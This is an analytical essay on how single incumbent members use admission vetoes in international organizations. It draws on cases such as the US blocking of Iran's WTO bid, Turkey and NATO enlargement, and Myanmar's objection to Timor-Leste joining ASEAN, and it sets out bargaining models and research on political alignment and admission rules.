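# Incumbent vetoes and politicized admission decisions in international organizations

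## How states are admitted, and where one member can stop them

A state that wants to join an international organization usually needs the consent of existing members, which sometimes withhold it over disputes unrelated to the organization's work. Iran, for example, applied in 1996 to join the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets the rules for most world trade. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, the United States blocked the request at 21 successive meetings of the WTO's General Council, where every member has a seat. The United States let the request through on 26 May 2005, a day after Iran agreed in talks with Britain, France and Germany to maintain its suspension of nuclear activities. Iran had not yet sent the WTO a description of its trade policy, so trade policy is unlikely to explain the change.

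Incumbents are the states that already belong to an organization when another state, the applicant, applies to join. Admission is the organization's decision to let the applicant in. Accession is the longer process that includes this decision, from the first letter to the applicant's ratification, the formal act by which it binds itself to the treaty.

Incumbents have wide discretion over most of the admission process, and the political scientist Christina Davis (2025), in *Who Joins the Club?*, argues that founders often want this discretion. They leave the admission criteria vague and have members vote on applicants, which lets them admit friends and keep rivals waiting. She finds that few organizations put applicants through a standard review of whether they comply with the rules. How much one hostile incumbent can do with this discretion depends first on the voting rule.

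### From signature to consensus

The easiest organizations to join don't require approval from existing members. Under Article 4 of the constitution of the WHO (1946), the United Nations' health agency, any UN member can join by signing or otherwise accepting that text. No organ votes on admission, so a hostile incumbent can't use a vote to block it. An incumbent can still oppose a state's admission to the UN itself, which the General Assembly decides on a recommendation from the Security Council.

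To join the WHO, a state outside the UN needs the approval of a simple majority of the Health Assembly, the meeting of all the members, under Article 6 of the WHO's *Constitution*. An existing member that wants to keep such a state out therefore needs about half the voters on its side.

A supermajority rule, which requires a set share of votes above one half, makes it easier to block an applicant, but one state still cannot do so alone. Under Article XII of the Marrakesh Agreement, the WTO's founding treaty, for example, two thirds of the members must approve an applicant's terms. The two thirds is counted from all members, not only those who vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. With today's 166 members, approval takes 111 votes, and 56 members can prevent it.

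Some organizations require two organs to act on an application, which gives opponents two chances to stop it. Under Article 6 of the *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (ASEAN), the Coordinating Council of foreign ministers makes a recommendation on admission, and the Summit of national leaders then decides by consensus.

Consensus exists when no member present formally objects, so the chair can declare the matter decided without a vote. Unanimity is stricter, requiring every member to vote yes, or at least none to vote no. Under its founding treaty, for example, NATO, the Western military alliance, invites new members "by unanimous agreement". One determined opponent can block an applicant under either rule, but the rules differ when that opponent is absent, because an absent state cannot break a consensus.

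### A two-thirds rule that members do not use

Members of an organization do not always follow its charter, but the WTO did once follow its written rule on admission. On 31 July 1995, the General Council sent Ecuador's terms to a postal ballot. *Ecuador's Accession for Ballot* (Raghavan 1995) reported that the 105 members at the time had thirty days to reply. Approval required 70 yes votes, and Ecuador had it by 16 August.

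In November 1995 the General Council adopted a different procedure, which the WTO's *Basic Instruments and Selected Documents* (2002) reprints. The Council now seeks consensus on accessions and votes only if consensus fails, though any member may still ask for a vote. If a member is absent, the others assume it has no objection. The Council admitted Grenada, Papua New Guinea, Qatar, and Saint Kitts and Nevis on this basis the same day. Six years later, ministers cited the two-thirds article, the consensus article and the 1995 procedure together in the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001).

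WTO members can still legally call a vote, but they hardly ever do. In *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making*, Van den Bossche (2025) lists the Ecuador ballot among the very few votes in the organization's first thirty years and writes that members prefer not to use the option. Consensus gives small states the same voice as large ones, at least in theory, and governments are more likely to carry out decisions they did not oppose. The arrangement rested on the expectation that a member would object only when a vital national interest was at stake.

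That expectation has weakened. In 2024 India blocked an investment agreement among 126 WTO members from becoming part of WTO law, although the agreement would have placed no obligation on India. The parties attributed the block to unrelated grievances, but India had long objected to negotiations that not every member had approved.

Members are now arguing about whether to change the rule. Naidu (2026), in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, shows that this would be hard because an amendment to the consensus article takes effect only when every member accepts it. Any state that wants to keep its veto can therefore block the change. Australia argues that no amendment is necessary, because the treaty already provides for voting when consensus fails. African, Caribbean and Pacific states, India and others defend consensus without qualification. On admissions, at least, the text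 seems to support Australia, since the 1995 procedure provides for such a vote. But applicants lack an incumbent willing to call one, and incumbents have reason to hesitate because the next vote may go against them.

### Where the procedure can stop

Even a member willing to call the two-thirds vote could do so only near the end of the procedure. There are several earlier blocking points, where a single member can stop progress. The list below follows the order in *WTO Accessions*, a guide by the US Trade Representative, and adds one or two informal steps from Iran's experience.

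1. Members have to discuss the request before they can decide on it. Iran's application got no discussion at all for five years because of American objections, according to Shana (2005), an Iranian news service. From 2001 it was on the agenda of every quarterly Council meeting, and the United States blocked it every time.

2. The General Council decides by consensus whether to set up a working party, the group of interested members that negotiates the terms. In December 2004 it did so for Iraq and Afghanistan and, at the same meeting, failed to do so for Iran. The American delegation said only that it was still studying the request, the same answer it had given for three years, as Dawn's *WTO to hold entry talks with Iraq* (2004) noted.

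3. The working party needs a chair. Iran got its working party in May 2005, but the status page on the WTO's *Iran* site listed the chairperson as "to be designated". Iran filed the required memorandum on its trade regime in November 2009, and in 2014 the WTO was still reporting that the working party had not met. The United States was blocking the appointment of a chair without publicity, and in 2016 an unnamed senior American official told *The Wall Street Journal* that a number of countries opposed appointing one. Iran Times, which reported this, added that Iran had done little of its own preparation, so the empty chair may have cost it less than the dates suggest.

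4. The working party meets, several times as a rule. Members read the memorandum, send questions, and point out laws that conflict with WTO rules. The process has no fixed timetable, so a member can draw it out by asking more questions. It can also object to formal meetings, as Georgia did with Russia's working party from 2006, according to OSW's *Russia is finalising negotiations with the WTO* (2011).

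5. The applicant negotiates access to its markets with individual members. One that wants more can put off closing its deal. These are demands about trade, and the procedure invites them.

6. The working party adopts the whole package, its report together with the applicant's commitments, by consensus. Without a package, the Council has nothing to vote on.

7. The General Council, or the Ministerial Conference that meets in its place, approves the terms. This is the step to which the two-thirds rule applies. In practice the members proceed by consensus here too.

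8. The applicant ratifies, and membership follows thirty days after the WTO receives the document. No incumbent has a say at this point. In the European Union and NATO, by contrast, every incumbent must ratify as well, which adds a blocking point in each capital.

The early steps suit a government that wants to block an applicant without explaining why. Nobody has to vote against the applicant, and saying that the application is still being studied gives no one a refusal to challenge. Blocking at this stage also has few drawbacks for the incumbent, because the applicant has not yet changed its laws or made deals that other members would be sorry to lose.

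### Three kinds of refusal

An incumbent can legitimately block an applicant that fails the organization's criteria, and a working party exists partly to find such failures. Israel had hostile relations with Iran, but in 2005 one of its delegates told reporters that Israel had no objection to Iran's accession if the working party's purpose was to bring Iran up to world trade standards.

An incumbent may also fear that an applicant that meets every criterion on paper will harm the organization's work by breaking the rules later or paralysing meetings. Some still have this worry about China's admission to the WTO in 2001. Davis notes that states seldom leave organizations and are rarely expelled, so members have to live with a mistaken admission for a long time. A refusal on this ground is harder to check than one based on a failed criterion because it rests on a forecast, but it does concern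 the organization's purpose.

An unrelated demand is a condition for consent that concerns neither the admission criteria nor the organization's work. A demand about Iran's nuclear programme fits this definition because the WTO has no standards on uranium. The evidence that the United States blocked Iran's WTO bid over the programme is circumstantial but strong. The three European governments had repeatedly offered to help with the bid in return for nuclear cooperation, and the block ended the day after the nuclear talks succeeded. American officials in Geneva declined to comment.

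In practice the boundaries are unclear, because vague criteria let an incumbent present almost anything as a condition of entry. Under the WTO's treaty, a state may join "on terms to be agreed", with no limit on what those terms may cover. Incumbents also have good reason to describe an unrelated demand as a matter of principle, or to say nothing. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a China-led grouping of ten Eurasian states, took no decision on Armenia or Azerbaijan at its 2025 summit in Tianjin. Pakistan had blocked Armenia and India had blocked Azerbaijan, according to reports in Azatutyun's *Armenian, Azeri Bids To Join China-Led Grouping 'Blocked'* (2025). JAMnews' *Azerbaijani-Chinese relations and the SCO summit* cites unnamed officials who attributed India's objection to Azerbaijan's friendship with Pakistan. India's foreign ministry instead cited "time constraints", as quoted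 in *SCO continues discussions on Armenia, Azerbaijan accession* (2025). From these accounts, an outsider cannot be sure that India blocked Azerbaijan or, if it did, why.

Timor-Leste applied to join ASEAN in March 2011. According to ASEAN's *Declaration on the Admission of the Democratic Republic of Timor-Leste* (2025), the leaders agreed in principle to admit it in November 2022, adopted a roadmap of requirements in May 2023, and decided in May 2025 to complete the admission that October. In early July 2025, news broke that Myanmar's military government had objected. Thai PBS World's *Myanmar opposes Timor Leste's ASEAN membership* quotes the military government's letter, which urged Timor-Leste to "refrain" from dealing with the National Unity Government, the junta's rival in exile, and threatened to reject its membership if it continued. Timor-Leste had hosted a liaison office of that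 rival government, and its president, José Ramos-Horta, had received the rival government's foreign minister in June 2024.

All three descriptions fit this objection. ASEAN's Charter binds members to non-interference in one another's internal affairs, so Myanmar could argue that Timor-Leste had failed a criterion. It could also argue that ASEAN cannot function if its members host one another's armed opponents. Or the junta may simply have wanted to cut off its rival in a civil war and used the admission decision to press for that. Two facts in Fulcrum's *Myanmar's Opposition to Timor-Leste's ASEAN Membership* (2025) favour this last reading. Malaysia's prime minister had met leaders of the same exiled government in May 2025, and Timor-Leste's position on Myanmar was already well known when the decision to admit it was made that month. Neither fact proves this reading, because Myanmar had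 no admission decision to use against Malaysia, and it may believe in non-interference even though the principle also suits it.

It was also unclear whether the letter amounted to a veto. ASEAN had stopped inviting the junta's leader and his minister to its summits in 2021, and Fulcrum called the effect of an objection from such a government a grey area. Ramos-Horta called the objection "irrelevant and insignificant", but in September his foreign minister travelled to Myanmar's capital and, by the junta's account, promised that Timor-Leste would not let "illegal organisations" operate against the government there. AsiaNews' *Dili closes doors to Myanmar opposition (for ASEAN membership)* reports that some analysts tie the promise to the coming decision on membership. They are probably right, although the account of the promise comes from the junta, which wanted it. On 26 October 2025 a senior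 Myanmar official signed the declaration that made Timor-Leste ASEAN's eleventh member.

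## How a single member turns its consent into bargaining power

If Timor-Leste's promise to the junta was a condition of its ASEAN seat, it was a small concession. Membership was worth a great deal to Timor-Leste, while Myanmar would probably have lost little by keeping it waiting a few more years. An incumbent in Myanmar's position can demand part of what the applicant stands to gain, and the applicant does better to agree than to stay outside. The general theory of bargaining therefore applies whether the demand concerns tariffs, exiles or the name of a country.

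### A bargain in numbers

Suppose membership is worth 100 units to the applicant, and one incumbent can block it but is indifferent to whether the applicant joins. Suppose too that any concession takes as much from the applicant as it gives the incumbent, as a payment in money would. Any concession worth between 0 and 100 units then leaves both sides better off than no deal. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, calls the amount at stake the surplus and expects two equally impatient sides to split it equally. The incumbent therefore gets a concession worth 50 units in return for its consent.

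The price rises if the applicant is more impatient. In the standard model, the two sides take turns making offers, with little time between offers, and the incumbent's share of the surplus is a / (a + i), where a and i are the annual rates at which the applicant and the incumbent discount future gains. If the applicant's rate is 15% and the incumbent's is 5%, the incumbent gets three quarters of the surplus, and the price is 75.

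The concession a member can extract for its consent shrinks if the applicant already enjoys some of the benefits of membership while it waits. If membership is worth 100 to the applicant and a partial agreement gives it 40 for as long as the talks last, only 60 is left to bargain over, and with equal patience the member gets 30. India has such an arrangement with the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose 48 members coordinate their controls on nuclear exports and admit newcomers by consensus. Hibbs (2024) explains in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* that a 2008 waiver lets India import nuclear goods for peaceful use without being a member, and that the group could revoke the waiver only by consensus. India still wants to join for other reasons, but it has little commercial reason to make concessions for membership.

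An alternative that the applicant can take only by dropping its application works differently. It helps in the talks only if it is worth more than the applicant would keep by meeting the incumbent's demand. If a rival organization offers the applicant 40, the incumbent can still demand 50, because the applicant keeps 50 by agreeing and the incumbent knows it will not leave for less. If the rival offers 70, the applicant can credibly threaten to leave, and the incumbent has to lower its demand to 30.

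Other members can penalize the incumbent for blocking an applicant. If their displeasure would reduce its payoff by 20 over the life of the dispute, the concession it can expect falls from 50 to 40. The concession falls by only half the loss because the incumbent and the applicant share the gain from ending the dispute. But members who want the applicant admitted may also offer concessions of their own. If they would gain 60 from its entry and bargain together with the applicant, there is 160 to divide, and the incumbent can expect 80. Supporters can therefore increase the concession by showing how much they want the applicant admitted.

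Turkey faced both pressure and offers after Finland and Sweden applied to NATO in May 2022. That June, the two applicants made commitments on terrorism and arms sales and Turkey lifted its objections, according to Coşkun's *Erdogan's NATO Gamble Paid Off, But Not Without a Cost* (2022). But Turkey's parliament had yet to ratify their membership, and Sweden was still waiting when President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan approved its bid at the July 2023 NATO summit. *Erdoğan's Change of Heart*, an analysis from the German Marshall Fund think tank, attributes the approval partly to timing. The Turkish elections were over, and allies who had held back during the campaign had begun to press him in public. Turkey's foreign currency reserves had also fallen, which made him less willing to risk a breakdown.

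Turkey also stood to gain F-16 fighter jets from the United States, which Sweden could not have offered itself. The Biden administration wanted to sell Turkey the jets but needed an argument to overcome opposition in Congress. After the summit, Biden said he was confident both that Turkey would support Sweden and that the sale would go through. GMF interprets the remark as linking the two, and suggests that Erdoğan stayed vague about the date of ratification to keep his leverage until others had honoured their promises to Turkey.

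Sweden made one set of promises to Turkey in 2022 and added another in 2023, when it pledged to help revive Turkey's application to the European Union. An incumbent that wins concessions for its consent at one stage can demand more at the next, unless the first deal rules this out. The EU's procedure gives members many such chances. *Reining in the Enlargement Vetoes* (2025), by the Belgrade think tank CEP, lists among these the granting of candidate status, the opening of talks, many steps within the talks, and ratification by all 27 national parliaments. In December 2024 Croatia stopped Montenegro from closing the part of its talks that deals with foreign and defence policy. The two countries' disputes included the ownership of an old naval sailing ship. Hristijan Mickoski, prime minister of North Macedonia, which Bulgaria is blocking, told a summit held by Euronews (2025) that the tactic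 "obviously works" and would therefore recur.

### What happens to the price in practice

The best statistics on what incumbents demand for their consent come from the WTO and concern trade. Pelc (2011), in *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?*, argues that incumbents demand more market opening from entrants whose markets are worth more to their exporters, as the example would predict, since there is more to divide. The poorest and richest applicants are exceptions. Members show restraint towards the poorest, and the richest obtain better terms because they negotiate well.

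Neumayer (2013), in *Strategic delaying and concessions extraction in accession negotiations*, examines which members join the WTO's working parties. Members choose whether to join, and he argues that they join to keep the option of delaying the applicant or extracting concessions from it. Using data going back to 1968, he tests whether members join when they trade heavily with the applicant or compete with it in the same export markets. However, a member with a lot of trade at stake might join just to follow the talks, so joining alone cannot establish the motive.

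Jones (2009), in *The political economy of WTO accession*, finds that the time from application to membership grew as more accessions were completed, and that later entrants accepted more obligations and lower tariffs. He interprets this as members learning from experience to bargain for more, though the pattern could also arise because easier applicants got in first.

Muthoo offers two reasons why some blocks last for years when a deal would leave both sides better off. First, governments commit themselves in public. A leader who announces a demand at home will lose political support for dropping it, which strengthens the demand abroad. If the applicant's leader has promised voters the opposite, neither can back down. Second, each side knows things the other does not. Every incumbent has an interest in saying that it can wait indefinitely, so it can prove this convincingly only by waiting.

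Another problem with unrelated demands is that many of them cannot be divided. A demand that a country change its name, for example, can hardly be half met in the way a demand for money can. If the applicant's government values membership at 100 but would lose 120 by giving way, the two sides cannot reach a deal unless someone adds to the offer.

### How the number of members matters

The more members an organization has, the more likely an applicant is to face an incumbent with a demand, like the one in the example. Suppose each of n members has a grudge against the applicant with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that nobody has one is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one potential blocker is 1 − (1 − p)^n. NATO had 30 members when Finland and Sweden applied. If each had a 5% chance of holding a grudge, the chance of at least one potential blocker would be about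 79%. The table keeps p at 5% and varies the size of the organization.

| Members | At least one grudge | At least two | At least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (ASEAN before Timor-Leste joined) | 40% | 9% | 1% |
| 30 (NATO in 2022) | 79% | 45% | 19% |
| 166 (WTO today) | over 99% | over 99% | 99% |

In a body of 30, requiring two objectors to block an applicant would cut the risk to about 45%, and requiring three would cut it to about 19%. In a body as large as the WTO, requiring two or three would make hardly any difference. Even if p were only 1%, an applicant to the WTO would have an 81% chance of facing at least one member with a grudge.

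These figures depend on members objecting independently, which is unrealistic because allies tend to share enemies. In the extreme case, where all 30 members always take the same view, the chance of any objection is 5% instead of 79%. But any objection then comes from every member, so requiring two or three objectors to block does not help. Real organizations fall between independence and complete agreement, so the formula probably overstates both the risk of a lone blocker and the benefit of requiring a second one.

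Some members are also more likely to object than others, because states quarrel more with neighbours than with distant countries. Suppose three neighbours each have a 40% chance of holding a grudge and the other 27 members each have a chance of about 1.1%, which keeps the average at 5%. The chance of at least one grudge is then 84%, slightly more than before. For an applicant with few neighbours in the organization and no old disputes, the 5% average is too high.

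Long procedures add to the risk. If each of the EU's 27 members had a 1% chance of raising a grievance at a given stage, an applicant would face a 24% chance of a block at that stage and a 74% chance of at least one block over five such stages. This calculation again assumes that the stages are independent, although much the same governments take part in several of them. Over a decade of talks, however, elections bring in new governments with new complaints.

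The formula also leaves out the incentive to object. A government with a grudge must still decide to block, and it is more likely to do so under a rule that rewards objecting. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023) model this incentive in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*. Several players bargain over repeated rounds to divide a fixed sum. At the start of each round, every player can announce that it will reject any share below a minimum it chooses. The announcement binds with some probability; otherwise the player finds an excuse to back down. A randomly drawn player then proposes a division, which passes if enough of the others accept.

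In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, if every player has to accept, there is always an equilibrium with wasteful delay because players hold out for too much. The delay grows with the number of players. If a deal can pass without one player's consent, none of the equilibria they consider has wasteful delay. The others can then leave out whoever asks for too much, so players compete to be included. Miettinen and Vanberg mention Erdoğan's public statements in 2022 as what appears to be the kind of tactic they have in mind.

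On this account, moving from unanimity to an all-but-one rule helps more than the fall from 79% to 45% suggests, because it also removes the advantage of being difficult. The effect on admissions is probably smaller than in the model, where every player wants a larger share and any player can therefore replace another. An incumbent that truly wants the applicant kept out is not competing for a share, and two such incumbents could still block admission together.

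### Whoever joins first

Each admission also changes who can block the next one. When two rivals both want to join a body that decides by consensus, the first to enter gains a veto over the second. Georgia gained a veto over Russia by joining the WTO first. Suppose membership is worth 100 to each rival and the existing members ask for nothing. The first to join gets 100 and can later demand 50 from its rival in exchange for consent, for a total of 150. The second is left with 50. Joining first is therefore worth 100 more than joining second, which is as much as membership itself is worth.

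If an applicant is likely to veto its rival once admitted, the rival's friends inside the organization can withhold their consent until the rival can join too. India and Pakistan both applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2016. Hibbs reports that some officials and observers argue that if the group admitted only one of them, the new member would veto the other from then on. China, which is close to Pakistan, made clear that it would not approve India without in effect opening the way for Pakistan. India insists that the group judge it on its own record. The NSG has made no membership decisions since 2018.

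The order of entry explains only part of that case. Neither country belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and membership in it is one factor the NSG considers when judging an applicant. Several important suppliers also doubt that either country is ready. These objections concern the group's own work and would remain even if the two rivals trusted each other completely.

One answer is to ask the first entrant for a promise. Rafael Grossi, a former NSG chairman, drafted a text under which a newcomer from outside the treaty would agree not to block another such state, according to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster. Hibbs objects that such a promise would compromise the consensus rule. The European Policy Centre has made a similar suggestion for the EU, that new members should be unable to block later accessions. Montenegro's prime minister, Milojko Spajić, has said his country would not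 join without full voting rights, according to The Brussels Times' *EU enlargement standoff*. Those rights would include the power to block accessions, which Croatia has used against Montenegro.

New members can change later admissions even where they have no veto. *The Dynamics of Enlargement in International Organizations*, by Gray, Lindstädt and Slapin, simulates an organization whose members vote for applicants they believe will pull its decisions their way. Members sometimes misjudge an applicant, most often one that is very unlike them. Once admitted, that applicant votes for others like itself, so one or two unusual entrants can shift the whole membership over time. The simulations mostly use simple majority voting, but other thresholds produce the same general pattern. The paper's examples include ASEAN, which agreed in 1997 to admit Myanmar despite warnings that the organization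 was losing sight of its purpose. In 2025, Myanmar was the member that objected to admitting Timor-Leste.

### Why powerful states might want everyone to have a veto

Powerful states usually lead the founding of international organizations, so it is puzzling that they so often give weak members a veto over admissions, which can be used to demand payments from powerful members. The common explanation is that unanimity makes an organization more legitimate. Schneider and Urpelainen (2012) argue in *Accession Rules for International Institutions* that powerful states also have a selfish reason.

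Their model has powerful members, weak members and an applicant that is unsure how firmly the weak members will hold out. Under unanimity, the applicant therefore does not know how little reform will get it admitted. If membership is valuable enough, it reforms ambitiously rather than risk rejection. This makes the organization work better, which benefits existing members.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, membership is again worth 100 to the applicant. A modest reform reduces that value by 20 and an ambitious one by 50. The powerful members prefer the ambitious reform but would rather admit a modest reformer than turn it away, so the applicant can ignore any threat to refuse it. Under majority rule, it chooses the modest reform and is left with 80.

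Under unanimity, a weak member must also agree. That member may be lenient and accept the modest reform, or strict and accept only the ambitious one. The applicant must choose a reform before it learns which type the member is, and it believes the member is strict with probability t. The modest reform brings it 100(1 − t) − 20 on average, while the ambitious one brings 50 for sure, so the ambitious reform is better whenever t is above 0.3. In general, t must exceed the extra cost of the ambitious reform divided by the value of membership, so the argument works only if membership is valuable. The powerful members gain if the extra reform is worth more to them than what they pay weak members for their consent.

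Suppose the applicant may face a hostile member instead of a strict one. The hostile member's demand has nothing to do with reform, and it will refuse any applicant until it gets its way. If the chance of meeting such a member is g, the modest reform has an expected payoff of 100(1 − g) − 20 and the ambitious one 100(1 − g) − 50. The modest reform is better by 30 for any g, so uncertainty no longer gives the applicant a reason to do more. If g is above 0.8, even the modest reform has a negative expected payoff.

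An organization can have both strict and hostile members. If t is 0.4, the applicant still prefers ambitious reform to modest reform, but it gives up on both once g exceeds 0.5. Schneider and Urpelainen's argument therefore holds when the risk of unrelated demands is small, but not when it is large.

Even if a hostile member is willing to sell its consent, the argument still fails. By the time the member names a price, the applicant has already spent 50 on reform, which it cannot recover. The two bargain over the full 100 and settle on a price of 50, leaving the applicant with no net gain. An applicant that expects this will hold back on reform. If it still wants to play safe, it will instead settle its disputes with every member in advance, which helps the members with grievances but does little for the organization.

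In an earlier version, Schneider and Urpelainen (2009) describe the predictions as consistent with the enlargement of the WTO, the EU and NATO. For the EU, the predictions seem to fit the Central and Eastern European countries that joined in 2004 and 2007 better than today's applicants. *Reform Without Transformation* (2025) compares that group with the six Western Balkan applicants. It assumes that a government reforms when the promised reward outweighs the political drawbacks, which requires clear conditions and a believable promise. The earlier group mostly had both, and neighbours such as Hungary and Romania settled their disputes outside the accession process. In the Western Balkans, vetoes over history and identity have made the conditions vaguer and the promise less believable, and governments have often passed laws without enforcing them.

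A report by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise concludes that members who block to win bilateral concessions have damaged the credibility of enlargement. Neither work can show how much of the poor reform record is due to vetoes, since the region's entrenched patronage networks and the EU's long run of crises may also have contributed. But a poor record is what one would expect if applicants believed that reform might not be enough.

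### Other reasons to keep unanimity

The oldest defence of unanimity is that it protects minorities. The economist Knut Wicksell, and later James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, pointed out that only a unanimous decision is sure to leave no member worse off. The argument is serious where admission imposes heavy duties. A NATO member, for example, promises to help defend every newcomer, so it may reasonably want a say in whom it defends.

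Buchanan and Tullock also saw that decisions become harder to reach as the required majority grows. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, find every major voting system unsatisfactory in some way. They attribute this to the difficulty of designing a rule that permits efficient decisions and still protects members' legitimate interests. A veto protects those interests, but a member can use it just as effectively to press unrelated demands.

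Another defence of unanimity is that nobody can force a government to carry out a decision it voted against. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli 2003) gives an example in which joint action would leave one country better off by 0.5 and the other worse off by 0.2. Together they gain 0.3, so over many such decisions both would do well to act whenever one of them wants to. But the losing country will go along only if it cares enough about future cooperation. If it does not, a majority decision fails in practice, and the best workable rule is to act only when everyone agrees.

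In the model, majority rule therefore works better for organizations whose members have stable governments, similar preferences and frequent decisions to make. The model also implies that organizations may switch from unanimity to majority rule as they grow but never switch back. The WTO's admissions practice fits this prediction poorly, since members moved from voting to consensus in 1995, although they left the written two-thirds rule in place.

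This defence applies more strongly to admissions when members must do more for a newcomer. If NATO admitted a state over one member's objection, that member might not defend the newcomer, and other states would have reason to doubt the guarantee. Members of a body that sets technical standards have to do far less for a newcomer, so overriding one member's objection would do less harm.

Weak states may refuse to join an organization in which others can outvote them. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* that founders offer vetoes and exit clauses to reassure them. They find that the more unequal the founding members were in power, the more likely the treaty was to contain such safeguards. Vetoes and exit clauses also seem to be substitutes. Exit clauses appear in 41% of the founding treaties that require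 unanimity, in 57% of those with majority voting and one vote per state, and in 77% of those that give some states more votes than others. At the founding of the International Monetary Fund in 1944, for example, Western powers kept their larger voting weights and gave weaker countries the right to leave.

These are correlations, but they suggest that an organization can attract weak states without giving each of them a veto over new members. Daßler and colleagues warn that powerful states in decline now use such safeguards to extort concessions. The veto is also available to members that never needed the reassurance, such as the United States, whose objections kept Iran waiting nine years for a working party.

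## How far political alignment decides who is admitted

The United States delayed Iran's admission over one dispute, but incumbents also favour friends and keep out rivals when they have no particular demand. Political scientists have measured this favouritism across hundreds of organizations. Their work shows that politics affects membership even in organizations with no political purpose, but it provides much less evidence about vetoes by a single member.

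### Allies join the same economic organizations

Davis and Pratt (2020), in *The forces of attraction*, examined 231 organizations between 1949 and 2014, all of which deal at least partly with economic matters. They chose economic bodies because allies naturally belong to the same military organizations, so shared membership there would prove little.

Each observation pairs one state with one organization in one year and records whether the state was a member. Davis and Pratt left out organizations that accept almost any state, such as the Universal Postal Union, and pairings ruled out by geography, such as Sweden and the African Union. That left 570,695 observations, and the state was a member in about 37% of them.

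The main measure of political alignment is the share of an organization's members with which a state has a formal alliance. It averages 15% and is zero in half of the observations. A second measure is whether the state is allied with the leading member, the one with the largest economy. The analysis estimates how the probability of membership varies with these alliances after accounting for trade with the members, the size and wealth of the economy, democracy, distance, colonial history and several other factors.

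A one-standard-deviation increase (27 percentage points) in the share of members allied with a state raises that state's probability of membership by about six points, from 35% to 41%. An alliance with the leading member raises it by 12 points, as much as alliances with more than half of the other members would. The effect is about as strong after the Cold War as during it. It is more than twice as strong in security organizations and weakest in environmental ones.

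Davis and Pratt give two reasons for favouring allies. Trade makes a country richer and so militarily stronger, which members welcome in an ally but not in a rival. Members can also offer admission in exchange for cooperation on security, a form of issue linkage, in which agreement on one matter depends on concessions in another.

The causation could also run the other way. Carnegie (2024) notes in *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations* that belonging to the same organization may itself draw states together. Davis and Pratt acknowledge that they cannot establish cause and effect from their data, but they also looked at 68 states that gained or lost at least ten alliances in a single year, as Turkey did when it joined NATO in 1952. Over the next five years, these states were more likely to enter organizations with their new allies and less likely to enter those of their former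 allies, which makes it harder to argue that membership came first. But a government that changes sides so abruptly has probably changed its economic plans too, and might have applied to different organizations anyway.

### What the 44% figure means

The study's best-known result is that political alignment accounts for 44% of membership decisions. Davis and Pratt reached this figure by comparing two models, one that predicts membership from alliances and one that predicts it from trade. A statistical procedure estimates how likely each observation is to come from each model. For example, Turkey's position towards the European Union in 2010 might have a 25% probability of coming from the alliance model and a 75% probability of coming from the trade model. Averaging these probabilities across all observations gives 44.1% for alliances and 55.9% for trade. When the models use only ties with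 the leading member, the alliance share rises to 56%.

The 44% figure does not mean that politics decided 44% of applications. The procedure divides everything between two explanations, so it assigns even a factor that fits neither, such as a border dispute, to one of them. The observations are also years of membership or non-membership rather than decisions, so a state that joined in 1950 and stayed until 2014 counts 65 times. Davis and Pratt defend this by arguing that staying is also a choice, and they find that alliances still matter when they count only new entries.

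The shares also differ between types of state. Among democracies about 30% of observations fit the alliance model better, against 51% among other states.

### Strict rules do not go with fewer admissions

If vetoes often kept applicants out, organizations with strict admission rules should admit fewer of them. Davis and Pratt can check this because they coded each organization's founding charter. They call admission rules strict if applicants need a supermajority, unanimity or the approval of a particular committee, as they do in 75 of the 231 organizations.

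The table compares the odds of each outcome in strict organizations with the odds in other organizations, other things being equal. The percentages are calculated from the published coefficients.

| Outcome | Coefficient on strict rules | Difference in odds | Statistical support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a member in a given year | 0.069 | 7% higher | none |
| Joining as a founder | −0.514 | 40% lower | strong |
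| Joining later | 0.248 | 28% higher | weak |
| Leaving | −0.238 | 21% lower | weak |

States were, if anything, more likely to join an existing organization if its rules were strict. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 1% lower odds to 67% higher odds, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that strict rules greatly reduce admissions on average.

This doesn't show that vetoes are harmless, because strict organizations differ from others in more than their rules. They also start with fewer members, which an admission rule cannot explain because it applies only to later applicants. More likely, founders who want a small group also write strict rules. A small group leaves more interested states outside, and some of them join later.

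The category is also too broad to isolate the effect of the veto. It groups two-thirds rules with unanimity, and it is based on what charters require, which may differ from what members do. The WTO's charter, for example, provides for a two-thirds vote that members don't use.

Alliances predict membership less well in organizations with strict rules, and Davis and Pratt conclude that geopolitics matters less there. But their measure counts an applicant's allies, while under unanimity the member most hostile to it matters most. Suppose ten members decide by unanimity. One applicant is allied with nine of them and has a bitter dispute with the tenth, while another has no allies and no disputes. The tenth member vetoes the first applicant, despite its 90% score on the alliance measure, and the second is admitted with a score of zero. Frequent vetoes by single members would therefore also weaken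 the link between alliances and membership, so the result fits either this explanation or Davis and Pratt's.

The ten-member case is not far-fetched. Bulgaria and North Macedonia are allies in NATO, and Bulgaria is blocking North Macedonia's path into the EU.

Davis and Pratt include one variable that comes closer to measuring a grudge, the number of deadly military clashes between a state and an organization's members. States with more of these clashes were slightly more likely to belong to the organization, although the statistical support is weak. This may be because neighbours fight each other and also join the same organizations. The variable would miss disputes over a country's name or its exiles, which rarely involve deadly clashes.

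### States that never apply

Most membership data also list both blocked applicants and states that never wanted to join as non-members. Stone (2023), reviewing Davis's book *Discriminatory Clubs*, points out that only her work on the trade regime includes separate data on applications and admissions.

In *Joining the Club*, Davis and Wilf studied the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose archives record when each state applied. For the years 1948 to 2014, they used these dates to measure how long 144 countries took to apply once they were eligible and how long 80 applicants then negotiated.

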